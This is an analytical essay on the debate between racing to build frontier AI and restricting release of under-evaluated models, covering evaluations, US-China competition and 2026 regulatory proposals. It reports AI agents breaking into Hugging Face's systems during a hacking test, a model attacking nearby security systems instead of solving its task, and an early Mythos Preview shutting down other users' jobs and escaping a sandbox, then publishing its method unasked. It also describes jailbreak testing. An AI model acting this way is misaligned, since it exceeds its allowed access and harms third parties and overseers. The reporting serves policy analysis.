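# Racing at the AI frontier versus restricting the release of under-evaluated models

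## Development, release and evaluation of frontier models

A frontier model is an AI model with general capability at or near the highest of its time. Few organisations can afford to build one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that building one costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms do so. Those firms, their governments and outside experts disagree about how fast to build these models and how much to test them before release.

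In its simplest form, the disagreement arises when a company has trained a model that may be better than anything its rivals offer but has not finished testing it. Each further week of testing gives the rivals a week to catch up.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model it was still testing. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, a critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

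OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported the effects of the company's caution: a two-week halt in one kind of training, a hold on its largest planned training run, and "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic, a rival developer, defended its own pace, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. Some people think 27 days of caution was too long, some think it was about right, and some think the company should not have been building Astra that fast in the first place.

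### From training to open weights

Some people use "deploy" for public release alone and others for any use at all, which causes much confusion. "Development" and "release" are clearer terms. Development is training a model and improving it before anyone outside the developer can use it. Release is making the model available outside the developer, whether to chosen partners, to paying users or to everyone. Some writers call this external deployment. There are several stages between the start of training and the widest possible release, and Astra went through most of them.

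The first stage is training, which begins with pre-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a phase in which the model learns patterns from huge amounts of data over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. During training, only the developer's researchers and their automated systems use the model. They can stop the run or delete the model, so almost everything is reversible. Theft of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is an exception, because the developer cannot switch off a stolen copy.

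A model under development may also run code and use tools, and if the barriers around it are weak, it can reach other people's computers. Shortly before the Astra announcement, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later deactivated one of the unreleased models involved.

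*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment, the next stage, as making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization". Employees use the model mainly to write code and do AI research. It often has fewer safeguards than a public product. Developers use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let a model change internal code or start training runs, which no outside customer could do. The company can withdraw the model from its staff in minutes, but tracing and undoing the model's work is harder, particularly if that work went into the next model. This stage also introduces new risks, since an employee may use the model to cause harm, or the model may use its wide permissions in ways nobody intended. OpenAI required Astra to pass tests of its behaviour before internal use.

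Developers usually begin external release with trusted access, which limits a model to vetted users, most often people who defend computer systems. Two days before Astra's public launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to give a small group of testers the model's most advanced hacking abilities, then extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic had restricted access further in April with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, only partner organisations that maintain important software received it, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Trusted access is meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The developer knows who its users are and can cut any of them off. However, a dishonest partner or someone using a stolen account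 can now misuse the model, and cutting off an attacker's access does not remove his knowledge of flaws he has already learned about.

With public release, anyone can sign up to use the model through a chat product or an API, a connection by which other software sends it requests. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, tighten filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. But far more people can misuse the model, and these measures can't undo an attack that has already succeeded. A model can also be at two stages at once. From September 3 the public could use Astra, while its strongest hacking abilities remained under trusted access.

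OpenAI did not take Astra to the last stage, which is to publish the weights for anyone to download. Users run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer can neither see what they do nor stop them. Bengio and colleagues point out that the safeguards on such models are easier to remove and that nobody can recall the models once they are released. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited this permanence in 2025 when he delayed an open-weight model to run more safety tests: "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (post quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

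### What evaluations test

A pre-release evaluation is a test of a model's dangerous capabilities, safeguards or behaviour, carried out before release by the developer, a government body or an outside group.

Capability tests measure the most a model can do. Testers often use a version without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. For one benchmark, OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs scripts in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how often Astra could turn them into working attacks. It chose recently disclosed flaws because older ones may have been in the model's training data. Experts also work with models by hand, and in one such test Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. In uplift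 studies, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who don't, which comes closer to measuring what release would change.

Other testers act as attackers and try to defeat the safeguards, which is called red-teaming. They disguise forbidden requests or split them up until the model complies. A trick that works is called a jailbreak. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Further filters back up these refusals, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attackers who would succeed.

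Behavioural tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and placed a tempting target nearby, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, pursued the target in 56% of tests. Astra did so in none.

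Companies turn the results into decisions using thresholds fixed in advance, and the wording of a threshold matters a lot. OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule out the critical level, but it did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until September 1. A rule that required proof of danger would have let work continue unchanged during those weeks.

A model is under-evaluated if its tests were too few, too short or too weak to support the decision to release it. The standard depends on how widely the model is released. Tests that justify giving a model to fifty vetted engineers may be far from enough for a public launch, and publishing the weights ought to require the most testing because they cannot be recalled.

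The same idea applies to internal deployment, as in the well-documented case of Mythos Preview. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no sign of coherent hostile goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic saw the worst behaviour only afterwards, in monitored use. It later explained that the automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions, the worst behaviour was rare, a small test group could not cover the variety of real use, and the one-day limit pushed people towards the most obvious failures. A longer test would have helped with some of these problems but perhaps not all, because more time does not remove every limit of evaluation.

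A company may also restrict a model because tests have shown that it is dangerous. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public mainly because tests had found strong hacking ability. This concern can easily be confused with the concern that nobody yet knows whether a model is dangerous. Clean results from good tests should resolve uncertainty about a model, but a known danger may require better safeguards or repairs to the systems the model could attack.

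### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person or state deliberately uses a model to cause harm, as when a criminal has it write an attack on a hospital's network. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, a researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite a warning to be careful.

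Some accidents look more like disobedience. In another test, an early version of the same model was instructed to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic was fairly confident that such behaviour came from reckless attempts to complete a task rather than from a separate hidden aim.

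Bengio and colleagues reserve the much stronger term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Hugging Face break-in was serious but does not meet that definition, because OpenAI could still turn the models off.

The three need different remedies. Withholding a model from the public stops most people who would misuse it, but does not protect against a model that goes wrong inside the developer's own network.

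### Three contests and two kinds of lead

"The AI race" is more than one competition. In one of them, companies compete for customers and investors, and a month's delay can hurt. In early September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them trying to look fast-growing to Wall Street and safe to governments. Many in the industry doubt that a company can safely slow down alone, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that they were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field.

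The contest between the United States and China is about national strength. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, take American "AI dominance" to mean developing and deploying the most capable models faster and on a larger scale than adversaries. By that standard, a delay at one American company need not set the country back if another American company is level with it, but a delay that binds all of them could.

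Armed forces, by contrast, compete over how well they use AI in intelligence, planning and weapons. An army can use a model that the public never sees. It can also gain little from an excellent model if its staff and systems are not ready for it. The contests affect one another, and pressure from the military one has created an opening in the commercial one. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after the company refused some of its terms on safety grounds, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

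The company that leads in development may not lead in release. A company leads in development if it has the most capable model, even if only its own staff can use it. It leads in release if it offers outsiders the most capable model available to them. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was better than its predecessors at many internal tasks and heavily used inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, by November, staff at both companies feared some unreleased models were too unsafe to release.

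A lead in development can speed up a company's own research. Release brings revenue, wide use across the economy and a good deal of public scrutiny. The gap between development and release also makes the state of the race hard to judge from outside. Frazier and Rozenshtein want the US government to survey companies every quarter about models they use only internally.

### The positions and what divides them

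Three positions describe this debate better than the division into accelerationists and "doomers" that was common until recently. Frazier (2026) argues in *The End of the AI Binary* that this division is a false choice, because one can want the United States to lead in AI and still refuse to release the best hacking tools into a country whose hospitals and water systems cannot withstand them. The old labels also lumped together people who want more testing before release and people who want development itself to slow.

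The first view is that companies and countries must keep building and using the most capable AI because their rivals will not stop. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued this when the White House began to limit access to new models in June 2026, the same month as an executive order on the subject. In a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he wrote that America was in a "global AI race" and that departing from its pro-innovation strategy would be dangerous.

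The second is that development may continue, but a model should stay with its developer or vetted users until adequate tests support a wider release.

The third view is that the danger begins during development, so development must slow. Its supporters disagree on how far to go. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development. Pacing here means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. A pause would stop the development of more capable models for a time, and some want to go further. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, said governments should immediately stop the creation of superhuman, autonomous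 systems.

The first two positions are compatible in principle, since a company can race in development and hold back in release. The third conflicts with the first directly. Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- How close are rivals, China above all, and would they hold back if the leader did? A long lead leaves room to wait. If the lead is short and the rival would not slow down, waiting costs more.
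- Does racing pay? The case for speed assumes that arriving first brings a lasting advantage, and that the race does not make the outcome worse for everyone, the winner included.
- How much harm does release add, beyond what people can already do with older models and other tools? If the answer is very little, long delays are hard to justify.
- What can testing detect, and how quickly? A requirement to test protects people only if the tests find the dangers that matter.
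- How much of the danger arises before release? If most of it does, restricting release leaves the larger problem alone, and the argument for slowing development becomes much stronger.

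## The case for keeping pace with rivals

Most people who want to build frontier AI quickly make a defensive argument. They accept that hurrying has dangers, but think a country that holds back will end up at the mercy of a rival that didn't, and that this would be worse. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Frontier AI shifts military and cyber power towards whoever has the best models.
2. At least one capable rival, in practice China, will go on building whatever the United States does.
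3. Falling behind that rival would be worse than the extra risk that comes from haste.
4. A country that is ahead can spend part of its lead on safety work, or use it to bargain for common rules.
5. So the United States and its allies must keep up, and preferably stay well ahead.

Keeping up with rivals and staying well ahead of them are different goals. If AI shifts the balance of power and China won't stop developing it, the United States has a reason not to fall behind. The case for a large lead depends much more on whether someone would use it well.

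### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series (2024). He compared the military advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expected automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If AI improved itself very quickly, he thought a lead of months might be enough.

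He also thought a lead would make the technology safer. With a lead of only two months, the United States would have to rush through the most dangerous period without stopping for checks, whereas a two-year lead would let it delay six months, for example, to get better assurances of safety. Once China saw that it had lost, Washington would offer non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules. He had little hope for a treaty before then, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it in secret.

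Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, keeps much of this reasoning but rejects the idea that the race has a finish line. It describes a continuing contest over who has the best models, who uses them most at home and who sells them to the rest of the world. Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that the right policies could widen the lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028.

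Those policies mostly concern compute, the supply of advanced chips for training and running models. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The United States restricts chip exports to China, but smugglers get some through. Chinese companies also rent banned chips in foreign data centres, which is legal because the export rules cover sales but not remote use. Anthropic wants both routes closed. Tarun Chhabra had already told the Senate on the company's behalf that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor the United States could control. Chhabra (2025) also criticised the Biden administration for moving too slowly.

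The other target is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. A lab can copy much of a rival's progress this way at a fraction of the cost. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs in February of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

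A lead of 12 to 24 months is consistent with the rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that ten times the compute is worth one to two years. Anthropic cites a study that expects an elevenfold advantage if export controls tighten. But Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, having shrunk from 12 to 14 even as Washington kept adding controls. Anthropic would answer that smuggling and distillation explain the difference. That may be right, but a longer lead would then depend on whether anyone can stop them.

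Anthropic also says that a neck-and-neck race weakens safety, because companies with a competitor close behind feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments grow reluctant to make rules. This has since become the most important part of the argument. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives as his reasons that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do.

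*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises and criticises a passage in which Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A country six months ahead could stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year. Either choice would delay its later capabilities by six months and, if the rival's speed didn't change, use up its lead.

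By Anthropic's own figures, the lead looks too short for the slowdown Amodei wants. He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but in May the company estimated a lead of at least several months. Chip controls and action against distillation are supposed to make up the difference. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead mainly to win, with some left over for safety, whereas Amodei wants one mainly to make slowing down feasible.

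### The case for releasing widely as well

David Sacks draws a much broader conclusion from the same race. He wants American companies to release their newest models quickly and to almost everyone. His strongest evidence is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights within days. Sacks wrote of the new push for federal agencies to approve models before release, "This is how you lose the AI race." He favours "permissionless innovation", with targeted measures against particular risks. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that Anthropic had proposed nearly the opposite five weeks earlier, when it called for a standing government power to block any frontier release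 that fails independent safety tests.

Sacks worries that a foreign company that can't get an American model, or fears losing it, may build its products on a Chinese one. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) says the Chinese model doesn't have to be better, only useful, available and widely adopted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) gave a similar warning in June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted customers under government pressure. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) reported that US senators had warned in a letter that a "black-box" government process could make American models look liable to sudden shutdown. Customers who have downloaded a Chinese open-weight model don't face that risk.

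Leavy (2026) goes further than Sacks, arguing in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that one way to win is to own the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months. But China may not keep sharing its best models. An expert interviewed by Fortune saw early signs that officials in Beijing were debating whether to withhold them from foreigners.

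Like Sacks, Anthropic wants fast adoption at home and large exports of American AI, and it fears that cheap, adequate Chinese models will win poorer markets. They disagree on whether the government should be able to hold back a model's release.

### The commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from winning this argument. It sells access to closed models, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that it competes with Chinese open ones. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hurt those competitors. When officials were considering limits on Chinese models in July, Sacks similarly said that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cites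 a source close to the administration who said that leading labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months.

The industry has been promoting the race for some time. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement just after President Trump's inauguration to tell him that America must win "the AI War".

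Anthropic's commercial interest does not make the argument wrong. Sacks has interests of his own as an investor in AI, and Anthropic has turned away business by refusing, since September 2025, to serve any company whose majority owners are in a restricted country such as China. But Anthropic's interest is a good reason to be more careful with figures that only it can see, such as its count of fraudulent accounts, than with figures that outsiders can check, such as chip production.

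### What a lead of months is worth

Aschenbrenner had in mind what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes Bostrom's definition of this as advantages sufficient for their holder "to achieve complete world domination". The defensive argument does not depend on such an extreme advantage. *China won't win the AI race* points out that people who expect only gradual economic and military gains may still see plenty of reason to race.

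But a government needs more than a model to gain even a modest military advantage. Anthropic says that a government could put a new AI capability into the field in "weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic's evidence for "weeks" comes from the war in Ukraine, where developers have cut the time they need to build and test military equipment. Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in the drones used there. Bauschard adds that fielding drones also requires finding minerals, building factories and training units, however well a model scores on benchmarks.

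I think this objection is strong for drones and much weaker for hacking, where the model's output is itself the attack or the fix. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Ding partly accepts this, but he thinks it is unclear whether Chinese law would make a lab hand over what it found, and he isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Even if AI helps both equally, a few months of sole access is worth having.

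Beyond hacking, the value of a few months depends on how fast AI improves. One reader complained that Ding had hardly considered AI systems that build better AI systems, and if those arrive soon, electricity is a poor guide. Aschenbrenner himself thought that months could be decisive only if progress became explosive. Even then there may be limits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence. The claim that a few months will settle the balance of power therefore relies on a forecast about AI progress that has little support from military history.

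### Whether falling behind is worse than haste

The claim that China will carry on is fairly easy to defend. Anthropic explained in June that a halt would be hard to police because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever kept going while others paused could take the lead. Goldstein (2026) quotes this in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* and adds that Beijing is unlikely to join a halt. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence and suspect American companies have inflated the threat. But the defensive argument requires only that China keep building better models, which it can do without racing to superintelligence.

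It is much harder to show that falling behind would be worse than haste. Haste is justified only if it reduces the expected harm from Chinese dominance by more than it increases the expected harm from accidents, misuse and loss of control. Judging this requires estimates of how much haste changes the probability of each outcome and how bad each outcome would be. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic attempts this calculation.

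Anthropic argues that Chinese dominance of AI would be very bad. Repression has always needed people to carry it out, and AI could remove that limit. Chinese labs also seem less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. When CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, tried a common jailbreak on a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

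Ding thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world, and compares the reasoning to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. Anthropic's paper also has an internal gap. In its bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones. The paper mostly argues that a near-tie is worse than a long lead, not that the United States is about to lose.

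Loss of control complicates the comparison further, because it could harm everybody, including the winner. Bauschard complains that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but treats the same systems as obedient weapons when he discusses China. That isn't quite fair, since Amodei also says that Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. But a reckless rival is a reason to hurry only if one's own hurried system would be much safer than the rival's. The case for speed should persuade someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely, but it should be much less persuasive to someone who puts the chance at one in ten, even if they agree about China.

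### Whether anyone would spend the lead

Leading companies have sometimes waited for the sake of safety, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Astra's delay lasted only weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

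A company also can't rely on its country's lead to slow down alone. If American labs were six months ahead of China but within two weeks of one another, a lab that stopped for six months would fall behind its American competitors long before Chinese labs caught up. Amodei therefore proposes that companies in democratic countries slow down together, and he notes that some forms of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles.

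That leaves much of the decision to governments. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety, since it has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that whoever wins AI, wins. However, Amodei reports that a later White House accord on superintelligence favoured putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, as he had proposed. Supporting inspectors is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress, so I think the accord is only weak evidence that the administration would use a lead this way.

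A lead over rivals also tends to shrink, so a government that wants to save its lead for a more dangerous moment may not have it by then. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that the big firms in both countries stay within about a year of one another because companies learn from each other's models and papers and hire away each other's researchers.

Leakage has one benefit for people who want to slow down. If Chinese labs learn partly from American models, slower American progress slows them too, so a given lead allows a longer delay than a simple calculation would suggest. *America First* suggests that American labs could slow the frontier together and keep their lead, but calls this speculation.

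### Whether a lead provokes China

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which then arms itself in response. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for never discussing it. Beijing's reaction to his September essay fits the pattern. Amodei had asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety, and Stan reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

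War is a more serious fear than angry statements. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous" at first, and he hoped a generous deal would prevent a last-ditch attack. But he would offer that deal only once America was clearly winning, when China would have the most reason to strike.

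Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme. They argue that politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and that it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But this reassurance depends partly on Beijing not believing the advocates of racing. If Chinese leaders became convinced that a few months' lead could be decisive, they would have much more reason to risk an attack.

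Advocates reply that a close race would be more dangerous than a clear lead. Aschenbrenner expected a close race to upset nuclear deterrence repeatedly as each side invented new weapons. Anthropic says that a large American advantage would deter aggression, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed from that position. Ding objects that tighter chip controls will make cooperation harder, though he allows that they might be worth it. The evidence since then is mixed. In the same month as the commerce ministry's outburst, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Some cooperation is therefore possible while the two countries compete, but a hotline is still very far from an agreement to slow down.

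The objection applies mainly to the pursuit of dominance. Despite his criticism, Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues and should stay strong enough to defend itself. A smaller lead would probably alarm Beijing less, but it would leave less time to spend on safety.

### From leading to releasing

The defensive argument depends almost entirely on who has the best model, not on whether the public can use it. Armed forces can use unreleased models, and Firefox's developers fixed their browser with one that ordinary customers couldn't get. A country's bargaining power and time for safety work also come from its lead in development.

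Fast release can even shorten the lead. Distillation requires a model's outputs, so every new account is a possible way to copy the model, and someone with the published weights doesn't need an account. If Anthropic is right about distillation, companies have a reason to release models first to customers whose identity they can check.

Sacks therefore needs some further claims. He could argue that sales pay for research, so delaying a product also delays the next model. This argument has some merit. Anthropic counts revenue and investment among America's main advantages over China, and a venture capitalist told Axios in June that the government's restrictions were "hugely bearish" for investors. But a few weeks' delay costs a company only the extra sales it would have made in those weeks, and it can usually keep selling its previous model.

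He also has to show that customers would turn to Chinese models instead of waiting or using a slightly older American one. Some would, but many American companies already choose Chinese models because they are cheaper, and releasing an expensive model sooner won't change that.

The case for keeping pace also assumes that customers who switch to a rival will stay there. Asia Society cites 2025 data from the coding tool Cursor in which the most popular model changed nearly every month, which suggests that lost customers can come back. Countries that build data centres around Chinese chips and models will find it harder to switch, and I find this the most convincing part of the case for wide release. But it mainly supports selling good, cheap models abroad, which don't have to be the newest or the most dangerous.

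Finally, the gains would have to outweigh the harm people do with the released models. Sacks trusts targeted safeguards to keep that harm small, so his case depends on how well they work.

Kimi K3 doesn't prove him right, because it appeared about a month after the first American restrictions, too soon for them to have done much to help Moonshot build it. But it does show that American rules can't stop a Chinese company from giving away a model of similar ability, which limits how long an American delay can protect anyone.

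Sacks's allies have a stronger argument when they complain about unpredictable decisions. Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules rather than case-by-case rulings on access. A foreign customer can plan around a testing period of known length, but not around an order that cuts off a model overnight. This is a good objection to how Washington acted in June, and a fixed testing period would address most of it.

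## The case for testing before release

People who favour testing before release are mainly asking for a fixed period between finishing a model and releasing it, long enough for someone independent of the company to look for dangers. Development would continue in the meantime, so the country could keep most of its lead.

Supporters of testing before release first argue that a company has less control over who uses a model once it is released. The company chooses its employees and can dismiss them, but it can't tell in advance which of its millions of customers want to attack a water system.

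Releasing too early is also harder to correct than releasing too late. A company that has waited too long can still release the model, but it can't recall weights it has already published. It can switch off a hosted model, whose weights stay on its own machines, but it can't undo harm already done.

Testing before release is worth more when the company can't withdraw the model afterwards, as a rough calculation shows. Let p be the chance that a model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, d the chance that another month of tests would find it, and H the harm it would cause if the model were released without them. If the company acts on what the tests find, the month is worthwhile when p × d × H exceeds the benefit people lose by waiting. Suppose p is 2%, d is 50% and H is $20 billion. The tests then prevent $200 million of harm on average. If the company could withdraw the model after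 a tenth of the harm had happened, the tests would prevent only $20 million. With these invented figures, a delay that costs $100 million is worthwhile for open weights but not for a hosted model.

Developers have a reason to do this calculation badly, because they bear much of the cost of delay while most of the harm falls on other people, as what economists call an externality. Courts could make a developer pay afterwards, but its lawyer would point out that a criminal chose to misuse the model, and the damage might exceed everything the company owns. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that the federal government should use testing to prevent harm instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. A rule that binds every developer also helps the careful ones, who would otherwise lose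 customers by waiting alone.

Delay also gives defenders time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calls the period before powerful attack tools become widespread a "defenders window", a phrase Lehane (2026) repeats in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The extra time is useful for software, because one company can write a repair and send it to millions of machines. But Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that attackers have a strong advantage in biology. Disease surveillance and medical stockpiles take years to build, so a few weeks' notice would help much less there.

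### Two proposals from June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI already let CAISI test models before release. In June, eight days apart, they each proposed making outside evaluation compulsory, but they disagreed about what should happen when a model does badly.

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei was wary of detailed rules because he thought nobody knew enough about the dangers to write good ones. He had seen the problem in Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up nearly all the compliance work. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and tests. Mythos Preview's hacking ability convinced him that disclosure was no longer enough. He now compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A model that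 failed to meet high safety standards would have its release "blocked or reversed".

The details are in the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay. One of Anthropic's triggers is training that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations. OpenAI's plan is in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
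|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | A model above 10²⁵ FLOP, from a developer with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | A place among "the most capable" models, with no figure given |
| Main dangers | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes these worse | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and progress towards AI that improves itself |
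| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator; later perhaps a government agency | The developer and CAISI |
| When outsiders test | Regularly, starting within six months of the law | Before public release, by a legal deadline |
| Who decides on release | The developer, unless an agency or court steps in | The developer |
| If the evaluator lacks time | The agency may treat this as a violation | The developer may release without penalty |
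| State laws on the same risks | Remain unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals | Give way to federal law |

Anthropic's framework is less like aviation regulation than Amodei's essay suggests. The FAA certifies a type of aircraft before it carries passengers. The framework requires an outside evaluator to examine a company's models and review its latest risk report, which the company must publish every six months. It doesn't clearly require the company to wait for the evaluator's verdict before each release, so a new model could reach the public between reviews. OpenAI would have testing happen before release but give nobody the power to act on a bad result.

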